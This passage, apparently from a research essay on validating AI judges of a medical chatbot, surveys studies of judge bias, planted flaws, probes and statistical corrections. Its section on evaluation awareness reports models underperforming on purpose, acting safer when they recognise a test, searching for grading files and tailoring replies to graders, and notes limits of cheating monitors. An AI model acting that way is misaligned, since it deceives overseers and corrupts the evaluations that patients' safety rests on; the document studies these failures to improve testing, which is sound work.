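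Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has been edited. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares each judge's agreement with itself when a request is reworded to its agreement when the request is repeated unchanged. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered scores and by at most 0.057 on the others. If a medical judge changes 5% of its verdicts when requests are repeated unchanged, an S of 0.95 is not evidence that irrelevant edits affect its verdicts.

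### Do stronger judges do better?

Stronger judges detect some faults reliably. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges by inserting flawed reasoning into the better of two answers, which should make a good judge change its verdict. Anthropic's Haiku changed its verdict 97% of the time and the larger Opus 93%. A specialised judge with only four billion parameters also reached 97%, so the flaws may have been easy to spot.

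The same study found that tone strongly affected leading models' verdicts. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, GPT-5.6 without its built-in reasoning kept its verdict only 9% of the time. When the rewrite sounded sad, Opus kept its verdict about 43% of the time. The study treats these changes as bias, which is right if the judge is supposed to assess accuracy. But an angry reply to a frightened patient is worse, so a judge of overall quality might have good reason to mark it down.

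AI judges still have difficulty finding exactly where something went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gave judges records of AI agents' work, each with 30 steps and one inserted error. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the right step 57.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the much older GPT-4.1. In 105 of its 133 wrong answers, Sonnet 5 named a later step, perhaps because the consequences of an error are easier to see than the error itself.

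Judges also have trouble with missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions, their three judges still rated completeness at about 3 out of 4. A medical judge with the same weakness might accept a reply that leaves out a vital warning.

These tests show that doing well on one kind of edit doesn't guarantee doing well on another. They use different edits from those of Bagaria and colleagues, so they don't show how a leading model would do on the same 493 pairs.

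### Do judges admit what influenced them?

A developer can leave the reply untouched and change only a label attached to it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They attached invented labels, such as the year the text was written or whether a person or a language model wrote it. They swapped the labels and checked whether the verdict changed and whether the judge's stated reasons mentioned the label.

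Date labels had some of the largest effects. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For GPT-4o, the difference was 16 points on stories and 30 on factual answers. The dates never appeared in either judge's reasons. Source labels had smaller effects, about 6 points for GPT-4o on factual answers, and hardly ever appeared in the reasons either.

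Labels still affected a judge's choices when it mentioned them. When Alibaba's Qwen3 235B judged factual answers, it mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons, but they shifted its choices by 32 points. On stories, it mentioned the dates in only 5% of its reasons, and they shifted its choices by 29 points.

Some of this influence could be sensible. A careful person who couldn't check a medical answer might trust one from 2025 over one from 1950, but should say that the date mattered. Choosing a story by its date is harder to defend. The judges were older models and had to keep their reasons short, so newer models allowed longer explanations might disclose more.

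Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make judges rely on evidence instead of labels. In most of their experiments, five small judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was better. The judges first saw labels that falsely attributed one paraphrase to a language model and the other to older software, and then saw the corrected labels. Between 76% and 85% of their verdicts changed after the correction. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference.

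It helped to make the judge quote evidence for each quality before giving any score. The judge then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. With this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the correction. Without labels, the judges also called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. This was correct for these pairs, but the procedure might also hide small, real differences. The study gives no confidence intervals.

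The judges' explanations changed substantially even when labels left their verdicts unchanged. DeLucia and colleagues' comparison of judges' and clinicians' reasons therefore doesn't necessarily show what led to the judges' verdicts. A developer can test a stated reason with another edit. If a judge says it failed the ibuprofen reply for not warning about bleeding, the developer can add only that warning and see whether the reply passes.

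### Right verdicts from the wrong features

A judge and its human evaluators can also rely on the same misleading feature. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the couples were. Their scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with one another but only about 0.12 with whether the couples exchanged contact details. Both took negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

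Relying on the wrong feature can also create false patterns. Pita cites a study in which four models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. On 10 of the 19 topics, the models' errors varied with who was being interviewed. On the topic of low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to reverse the apparent difference between the groups.

Pita proposes splitting a construct into narrow yes-or-no questions, having the model quote evidence for each answer, and combining the answers with an explicit rule. For the medical chatbot, the questions could be:

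1. Does the reply approve a drug?
2. Does the patient take something that interacts dangerously with it?
3. Does the reply warn against the combination?

The reply fails if the first two answers are yes and the third is no. A developer can compare this rule with the judge's ordinary single verdict:

recovery gap = F1 of the single verdict − F1 of the rule

F1 measures accuracy and falls when a judge misses real cases or raises false alarms. If the gap is large, the single verdict matches human judgments for reasons the narrow questions don't capture.

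A follow-up, *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026), applied this method to AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded language model. AMALIA had to recognise when a text took a moral stance on authority. Its agreement with trained people was within six points of what models eight to thirteen times its size achieved, but the rule reproduced only about half of its performance. A larger model closed the gap on the same texts, so the gap doesn't seem to have come from the texts or their translation.

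A large gap might mean that AMALIA used a shortcut or that it answered the narrow questions badly. A gap of zero shows only that the model can reach equally good verdicts by following the rule's steps. Pita acknowledges that this doesn't prove the single verdict follows them. Editing a case to change the answer to one question at a time, for example by adding the warning, would test whether the single verdict depends on that answer.

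### What edited cases leave out

People still have to decide which edits matter, and they can all make the same mistake. In 2005, American paediatricians would have said that changing "wait until your child is three before giving peanuts" to "start early" made a reply worse. A judge that scored the edited reply lower would have seemed to respond to the quality of the advice, even though the edit had improved it.

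Edited cases also test only the features that someone thought to change. A developer who tests dose, tone and length learns nothing about how the judge scores replies that contain self-praise. If the judge rewards self-praise, a chatbot trained against it may learn to praise its own replies before the developer discovers the problem.

Other qualities don't depend on any one small change. When a patient with advanced cancer asks about the odds of survival, one reassuring sentence may be kind and ten may hide the answer, but no single added sentence turns kindness into evasion. The judge also has to assess tone here, so the developer can't treat a change of tone as irrelevant without first deciding how blunt the reply should be. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* acknowledges that its method can't measure qualities for which nobody can specify a clear minimal edit.

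## Can a judge be tested on questions people cannot check?

A developer who edits a reply to test an AI judge knows the right verdict only if someone knows how the edit affected the quality of the advice. For some questions, nobody knows. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot whether a newly approved drug is safe to take with three others, when no trial has tested that combination and no pharmacist has seen it. The judge will still return a verdict on the chatbot's answer, but there is no trustworthy reference label to compare it with.

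Researchers have no answer key for questions people cannot check, so they use several substitutes. In each case, they test the judge on something people can check and assume that the result carries over.

| Substitute | What the developer does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard tests | Trains the judge on easy cases, then scores it on hard ones whose answers were hidden | Hard cases with known answers resemble those without |
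| Sandwiching | Lets non-experts supervise the judge and experts score it later | A method that works below expert level also works above it |
| Planted flaws | Inserts faults and records where they are | Natural faults are about as easy to notice |
| Later outcomes | Stores the verdicts and waits | The outcome depends mainly on what the judge assessed |
| Proofs and experiments | Lets a proof checker or a laboratory settle the answer | The proof or experiment answers the judge's question |

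### From easy questions to hard ones

Tests for GENIES, a 2023 benchmark, show how much an easy-to-hard result depends on the choice of hard cases. Researchers trained reward models, built on Meta's LLaMA-30B, to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. They then tested the models on 69 shifts from one kind of material to another. To distinguish a failure to generalise from a lack of ability, they also trained a model directly on each new kind of material and treated its accuracy as the most that could be expected. Their main measure was the share of answers within a model's ability that it still got right after training on other material.

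Average accuracy was 85% when the new material was harder or merely different, such as university mathematics instead of arithmetic or Spanish instead of English. It was 53%, about what guessing would give, on tests that set the intended rule against a tempting wrong one, such as agreeing with the user or repeating a common misconception. Larger models did better on the first group of tests but not on the second. Models trained on requests such as a grocery list for a healthy meal did badly on TruthfulQA, a test of popular false beliefs. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to favour text resembling what people write on the internet.

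LLaMA-30B is now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but the contrast between the two groups still matters for test design. A medical judge trained on headaches and tested on rare cancers could do well while simulating its annotators, so the hard cases have to include some that the annotators would get wrong.

### Weaker supervisors, stronger models

Sandwiching tests a model on questions that some people cannot check. The model is more skilled than one group of people and less skilled than another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) explains that only the less skilled group, or people whom the researchers have deliberately hindered, may help train the model. The researchers use the experts' answers only to score it.

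For the medical chatbot, hurried annotators would supply the training labels and pharmacists would score the judge. If the judge rejected the ibuprofen reply that the annotators had approved, the training method would have produced better verdicts than its supervisors gave. The developer could then use the same method with pharmacists as the supervisors and no one more expert to check the results, but would be guessing that it still works. Annotators miss drug interactions because they are in a hurry, while pharmacists share mistakes that come from their textbooks, and a method that corrects the first kind of mistake may not correct the second.

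Sandwiching also needs experts who outperform the model. Where none exist, a recorded fact can supply the correct answer instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five people were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 50% to 70%. Only 53.8% of the labels they gave to 48 training pairs were right.

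The researchers then trained a language model without any of these labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, using the score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability, weighted by the constant α, is high when the model can infer each label from all the others. Giving every example the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

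On the blog posts, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct answers. Examples labelled by the five people did worse. The method also matched training on correct answers for mathematics and TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues then used it to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot outputs, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on mathematics and code. But another reward model scored both assistants, so this comparison relies on an AI judge.

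To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model's labels matched this preference no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems reveals it. A clinic's policy on giving a prognosis could be just as impossible for the model to infer. Labels can also score well by following any consistent rule, and "what a hurried annotator would say" is a fairly consistent one, so a high score can't show which rule the labels follow.

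In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept the flawed supervision and added a description of its flaws to each training example. In one experiment, a small model checked one-digit sums. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and s for accepting it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A label gave the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a level the model had never seen.

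False agreement fell from 47.9% with ordinary training to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The two figures for ordinary training add up to nearly 100%, so both are probably shares of all the sums, which would mean the model accepted almost every wrong one. Six of the nine training runs produced the improvement, and the other three failed.

The training rewards were also only partly misleading. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earned a higher reward than accepting it, so the model could learn honest checking from the less suggestible evaluators. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for "unbiased" text, the model produced even-handed results 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels and 82.0% before any of this training. In both experiments the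 researchers knew how biased each example was, whereas the developer of a medical judge would first have to find out which annotators miss which interactions.

### Planting flaws

Christiano and colleagues considered using planted flaws in training. Planted flaws can also be used to test a finished judge and to estimate how many natural flaws it has missed.

Suppose a pharmacist hides 50 dangerous replies among a chatbot's ordinary ones, and the judge flags 40 of them, or 80%. The judge also flags 20 faults in the chatbot's own replies, which the pharmacist confirms. If the judge catches these natural faults at the same rate, there were about 25 of them (20 / 0.80) and it missed five. But if natural faults are harder to notice and the judge catches only 40%, there were 50 and it missed 30. The pharmacist would see the same number of flags in both cases.

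Natural examples can replace planted ones, but they have a similar weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to check whether models cheat in its tests. To estimate how often the monitor misses cheating, AISI ran it on cases that people had identified by hand. AISI still reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed other cases. The hand-identified set could not include cheating that people failed to recognise, and the monitor may be worse at detecting that kind.

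Planting has a limit of its own, since nobody can deliberately plant a danger that medicine has yet to discover.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later research can answer questions that no expert can answer now. The peanut trial of 2015, for example, settled a question that specialists had got wrong in the early 2000s. A developer could in principle store a judge's verdicts and check them when such a result arrives, but a judge from 2005 would have been out of use long before 2015. Testing a current judge on the old question would not help either, because its training data almost certainly include the trial.

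Outcomes that arrive sooner can still be weak evidence. Suppose 1% of patients would suffer serious bleeding within a year anyway, and a new combination of drugs raises this to 2%. By Bayes' rule, one patient who bleeds doubles the odds that the combination is dangerous, while one who doesn't lowers them by about 1%. A study would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

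The judge can also determine which outcomes the developer sees. If the chatbot sends only the replies that the judge passes, harm to patients may reveal some that the judge should have rejected. But nobody receives the rejected replies, so there are no outcomes to show which of them were safe. Sending some rejected replies at random would solve this statistical problem, but no clinic should give patients advice that its judge has marked as dangerous just to test the judge.

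### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics allows a faster check. An AI judge can first grade a proof written in ordinary prose, and someone can then translate the proof into a formal language in which a computer verifies every step. The judge's verdict can be compared with the computer's result, which doesn't depend on a human grader's opinion of the argument.

The answer key depends on the translation. If the formal statement is slightly weaker than the original theorem, the computer will accept a proof that doesn't answer the question, and a judge that rejected the prose version may have been right. A failed translation also doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because the translator may have missed a step.

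Experiments can also test a judge's claims about the world. A judge could rank ten proposed drug molecules by how strongly they should bind to a target before a laboratory measures them. The measurement would test the ranking but not a verdict that the best molecule is safe for patients. Value judgments are harder to test this way. An experiment could measure how patients feel after hearing a blunt prognosis, but people would still have to decide how much distress the truth is worth.

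### Rebuilding the text from the label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that needs no answer key. Economists use language models to label texts, for example to mark company news as positive, neutral or negative, and Hansen argues that human labels are sometimes too subjective or careless to serve as a standard. Her test asks whether a label helps to reconstruct the text it came from:

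1. A model labels the original passage, for example as "negative".
2. The model writes 100 new passages with that label, guided by a broad description of the original's topic, length and style.
3. A second model turns the passages into lists of numbers, and the researcher calculates the average similarity between the new passages and the original.
4. The researcher repeats the comparison with generated passages in place of the original, which shows how much similarity to expect if the label is right. If the original's average falls in the lowest 5% of this range, the test rejects the label.

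The result counts only if the model assigns the intended label to at least 90% of the passages it generated. Passages written for different labels must also be distinguishable.

The label "negative" passed the test for a warning about market conditions in a bank's annual report, with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. When the model wrongly reported that the same passage discussed investments, the test rejected the label, with a similarity of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.59. The test also rejected some sensible labels, including one for a passage that did discuss new technology. With a five-point scale, the first condition failed for two of the five passages. The model had labelled both "mostly negative", but it gave that label to only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative.

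Hansen then applied the test to two samples of 100 sentences from financial news, one where human raters had agreed and one where they had often disagreed.

| Sample | Labels that passed the test | Labels that matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| High human agreement | 82% | 92% |
| Low human agreement | 68% | 65% |

The raters had chosen "neutral" in every case where the model disagreed with them. The test accepted all of the model's "negative" labels in these cases and about half of its "positive" ones. Some of the sentences could plausibly affect a share price, so the model may have detected something the raters missed. Hansen says no ground truth exists to settle which method is right.

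She also identifies an error that the test can't detect. If a model labelled every positive text "negative" and every negative text "positive", and made the same swap when writing, all its passages would match. Hansen considers this very unlikely. Judge B has a more ordinary version of the problem, because it uses "safe" to mean "looks safe to a hurried annotator". It would label the ibuprofen reply safe, write similar clear and polite replies when asked for safe ones, and label those safe too. Judge B would pass because the test checks whether a model uses a label consistently.

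Testing safety judges would involve two further difficulties. A model may refuse to write the dangerous medical advice that the test requires, and Hansen notes the same problem with hate speech. Also, two replies that differ only in the dose have nearly identical text, so a measure of overall similarity could easily miss the difference.

### Looking inside a judge

All of these methods examine only the judge's inputs and outputs. When a language model processes a reply, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect particular facts from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. For a medical judge, probes could provide evidence about which features of a reply produce the verdict, such as a drug interaction or the lack of any mention of a doctor.

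Mallen and colleagues tested probes on 96 "quirky" models, which they made by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. They trained each model to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared with a question and to make a systematic mistake if the name was "Bob". When Bob's name appeared with an addition problem, for example, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

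The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions alone and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To put the result in context, they calculated:

share of gap recovered = (probe's score − low score) / (high score − low score)

Probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers gave the low score, 0.53 on average, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions gave the high score, 0.87. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between the two, for a score of about 0.79. Without the step from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. Results varied by subject, and on one set of science questions the same kind of probe recovered only 40%.

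The activations therefore contained the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. A probe with access to the correct labels could detect the truth almost as well in Bob's contexts (0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). If a medical judge passed the ibuprofen reply while a good probe indicated danger, the developer would have reason to suspect an evaluation simulator. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people or the model, as long as it makes different mistakes.

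But the same result shows that finding a fact inside a judge is not enough, since Bob's answers did not reflect information that the model plainly had. A probe can show that a judge represents the danger of taking warfarin with ibuprofen, but not that its verdict depends on that information. To test that, a researcher has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the verdict changes, much as an edited test case alters the reply.

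Probes are meant to distinguish the correct answer from the model's answer, but the two are the same on Alice's questions, so a probe could learn to read either. Most probes in this study followed the correct answer. That may be harder to achieve elsewhere, because the researchers had trained each model to answer correctly for Alice and had tied the errors to a single name.

#### Three harder conditions

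*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods under less favourable conditions. Like a judge, the models had to decide whether solutions and statements were correct and whether computer commands were malicious. Some methods used probes and others used prompts. None could use correct labels for the hard task, though some trained on labelled statements about easy questions, such as which of two things is larger.

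In one set of tests, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The most damaging distraction was somebody's opinion, which is also what an evaluation simulator follows.

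Canavan and colleagues found the same problem with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A developer who saw only the answers would not know that the method was measuring the wrong quality.

The second condition was a lack of bad examples. In real use, most of the material a judge evaluates is harmless, so the researchers trained on sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe. The only method that scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones was a probe trained on the easy statements instead of these sets. It scored 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models and 0.67 with the smaller one.

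The third condition mixed mathematics with political claims that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the political claims. On the study's measure, 50% means equal confidence in both, and no method that worked without correct labels reached 60%. A medical judge with this fault would be about as confident about how bluntly to give a prognosis as about a dose of paracetamol.

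Combining several probes, or mixing easy labelled questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped only in some cases. The results come from Llama models released in 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the study did not test retraining the whole model. An unsupervised probe separates statements into two groups without showing which group is true. The researchers used the known answers to decide, which made the tests easier. On questions that nobody can check, a developer would have to decide some other way and might not notice a wrong choice.

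#### What the tools can do now

GENIES found limited gains from internal methods in 2023. On its 15 hardest changes between training and test material, the best internal method beat ordinary training by 8%. Tools have improved since, but two leading teams no longer have explaining a whole model as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, and Anthropic's team followed a year later.

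Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that use internal activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a probe flags a judge's verdict, that is a good reason to send the case to a pharmacist, but getting no warning is weak evidence that the verdict is sound.

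### When a model recognises a test

Every method so far assumes that a judge behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. This is doubtful for models that can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might exploit this by doing badly on purpose when a test measures dangerous abilities, or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

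AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a model considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure doesn't show how often the model would consider the same thing in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would hardly help it distinguish tests from real use, because the likelihood ratio would be only 0.96/0.90, or about 1.07. If it did so in 5% of real tasks, the ratio would be about 19.

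Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. A test that the model recognised would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

These findings concern models whose own conduct is being evaluated. A judge grades someone else's reply against a set of criteria, so the 96% figure can't be applied to it. It may also have nothing to gain from grading differently in a test. But a judge could still have the ability to notice that material is artificial. Validation cases often look different from live traffic because they have tidy questions, a familiar benchmark's format or faults that are too neat. A judge that graded such cases more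 carefully would have a lower false-pass rate in validation than in use, even if it did not intend to deceive.

A developer can look for this by hiding flaws in live traffic. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the dangerous flaws planted in an obvious test and 80% of equally difficult ones planted among real replies. With 200 cases in each setting, the 15-point gap would be hard to explain by chance, but with 20 it could easily be chance. The developer can also give the judge the same replies twice, once with a note that the verdicts are part of a test and once with a note that they will decide what patients see. The note should not affect the verdicts.

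The chatbot can also mislead a judge if it recognises that its reply is about to be scored. Hobbhahn describes models that reason about what the grader wants and search for files containing the grading program. A chatbot that knows it is being judged can tailor the reply to the judge, which may then correctly pass replies that patients would never have received.

A model's written reasoning reveals a suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos that seemed to depend on recognising a test, though the model did not mention this in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to look for unwritten awareness and alter it during a test. A developer who rents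 a judge from another company usually sees only its text, and would have to rely on planted cases or on that company's own checks.

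## What evidence would justify relying on a judge?

Expert panels, edited replies and planted flaws all give a developer some evidence about an AI judge, but whether that evidence justifies using the judge depends on the job. A judge that can tell which of two chatbots is safer may still be far too lenient to be the last check before a reply reaches a patient.

### An argument for a stated use

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed in 1992 that validation should be an argument. In his approach, nobody can call a test valid without knowing how its scores will be used. Anyone who wants to use the scores lists every claim that leads from a score to a decision, finds evidence for each claim and looks for anything that would defeat it. The decision depends on all of the claims, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

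A developer might plan to have the judge read each of the medical chatbot's replies about medicines before the patient sees it. If the judge fails a reply, the software withholds it and a pharmacist answers instead. The plan covers adult patients, questions in English, and the current versions of the chatbot and the judge. Four claims connect the judge's verdict to the decision to show or withhold a reply.

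| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict follows the written criterion | Repeated runs, and edited replies that measure both S and R | The judge fails a safe reply because its tone is curt |
| The judge would do as well on other replies of the same kind | A random sample of live replies that nobody used to tune it | It passes many more dangerous replies in a new sample |
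| The verdict reflects danger to the patient | Pharmacists' verdicts, tables of drug interactions, later outcomes | The judge passes the ibuprofen reply |
| Withholding failed replies leaves patients better off | Error rates in live use, and how quickly pharmacists answer | Patients wait days for answers to urgent questions |

Kane calls these steps scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A judge's agreement with the hurried annotator on a random sample is evidence that it will keep agreeing with that annotator. It is only weak evidence for the third claim, which is false for Judge B. The minimum protocol from Norman and colleagues mostly tests the first claim, although its benchmark of correct answers is also relevant to the third.

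### Fitting a network of relations

Some philosophers require more than a chain of claims. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what it takes to measure a capability such as reasoning. On the inferential account, which is close to Kane's approach, the evidence must support the conclusions people draw from a score. On the causal account, a test measures a capability only if differences in that capability cause differences in the scores. On the nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations with other constructs and with observable things, and the scores must fit that network.

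Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. He argues that it defines constructs more fully than the inferential account does and avoids the causal account's strong assumptions about what exists.

A network for dangerous medical advice would predict that a good judge fails a reply more often as the recommended dose rises above the safe maximum. Adding warfarin to a question about ibuprofen should change the judge's verdict, but adding a friendly greeting should not. Its verdicts should also match pharmacists' ratings of danger more closely than ratings of politeness. Judge B would satisfy most of these predictions, so the number a judge satisfies matters less than whether any of them would distinguish Judge B from Judge A.

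The two approaches work well together. The developer can use Kane's argument to identify which decision the evidence has to support, and the network to devise tests of the third claim that go beyond collecting more labels. If a prediction fails, though, the developer has to find out whether the judge or the network is wrong. The causal account's assumptions seem less demanding in medicine than Freiesleben's objection suggests, because a drug interaction exists whether or not anyone measures it. They are harder to accept for a quality such as kindness.

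### Three jobs for one judge

Suppose the medical judge passes 20% of dangerous replies and fails 5% of safe ones. Whether those error rates are acceptable depends on how the developer uses the verdicts.

To rank two chatbots, the developer mainly needs the judge to make mistakes at the same rates for both. If 6% of the first chatbot's replies and 4% of the second's are dangerous, the judge flags 9.5% and 8.0% respectively. It understates the difference but gets the order right. If the second chatbot's unusual style raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 8%, the judge flags 10.9% of its replies and wrongly ranks it as less safe than the first.

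The evidence for this use should therefore include labelled replies from both chatbots. The developer would need about 1,050 safe replies from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 8%.

When the judge supplies the reward in training, its error rates from before training are a poor guide, because training favours the dangerous replies that the judge passes. The developer needs experts to grade new replies at regular intervals and to keep those grades out of the reward. With 200 replies at each check, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the experts' pass rate from 90% to 80%. The developer should also decide beforehand when to stop training, for example if the judge's score has risen at two successive checks while the experts' score has not.

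When a judge is used to block dangerous replies, its false-pass rate matters most. If 100 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, the judge stops 80 and lets 20 through. It also withholds 495 safe replies. That is a large improvement over having no check, but patients are worse off if the judge replaces a pharmacist who read every reply and missed only five dangerous ones. Anyone arguing for a judge therefore has to say what the alternative is.

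### Correcting for known errors

Ranking and monitoring often require only an estimate of the share of replies that are good. The correction introduced earlier gives this estimate by subtracting the false-pass rate f from the judge's pass rate and dividing the result by 1 − a − f, where a is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of replies, and in a labelled sample it passes 20% of unsafe replies (f) and rejects 10% of safe ones (a). The corrected estimate of the share of replies that are safe is then 0.60 / 0.70, or 85.7%. But if unsafe replies are harder to spot in live use and f is really 50%, the true share is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. The judge passes 80% of replies in both cases, so we can't tell from its pass rate that the correction is wrong.

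*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction still works when good replies are more or less common in use than in the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, can then become biased. It starts from the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in the labelled sample, which depends on the mix of good and bad replies. The correction above needs only f and a to stay the same, so it would still work if familiar kinds of drug interaction became more common at a clinic, but not if new kinds appeared that the judge scores less accurately.

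The number of labels limits the precision of the correction. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled replies, the paper's method gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 95% for the first example, even if the judge grades millions of replies. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most replies are good. Splitting the same 200 labels into nearly three good replies for each bad one would narrow the interval by about 15%.

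Weak judges make the correction much less stable. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The models accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. With a at 4% and f at 75%, the formula divides by 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes almost five points in the corrected figure.

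AICET also tried combining the 14 judges. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most judges were lenient. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8%. A statistical correction reduced it to 1.2%, but people had to spend about 200 hours labeling the outputs of five models.

### How many labels can a judge save?

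A developer who has to pay for human labels anyway could estimate quality from those labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when adding a judge makes the estimate more precise, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of replies.

If the judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for it to help. At 10% each, when half of the replies are good, 100 labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as about 178 labels alone. At the same error rates, the judge makes the estimate less precise once more than 83% of the replies are good. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, none of seven judges was accurate enough to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

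Part of the problem is that this method uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also uses the labels as direct evidence about the chatbot. It estimates the chatbot's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that best fit both the human labels and the judge's verdicts while keeping each error rate within a range that the labels make plausible.

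The limits add some bias, but they prevent a handful of labels from producing an absurd estimate. They reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all replies alike. A version that first groups replies by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, as much as 43% more labels would for an unbiased estimate. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same chatbot, and that the judge's decisions are independent from one reply to the next.

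Better statistics can't remove the need for labels when the judge is no better than the system it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that no correction can then reduce the number of labels by more than half. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels:

value of each label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

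Suppose the chatbot gets 90% of its replies right and the judge gets 90% of its verdicts right. If all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, is 0.44, and 100 labels give as precise an estimate of the chatbot's accuracy as 180 would without the judge. If they are all false passes, the judge has passed every reply, and its verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed. The result matters most for new models, which may be more accurate than any judge available to grade them.

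### Showing that failures are rare enough

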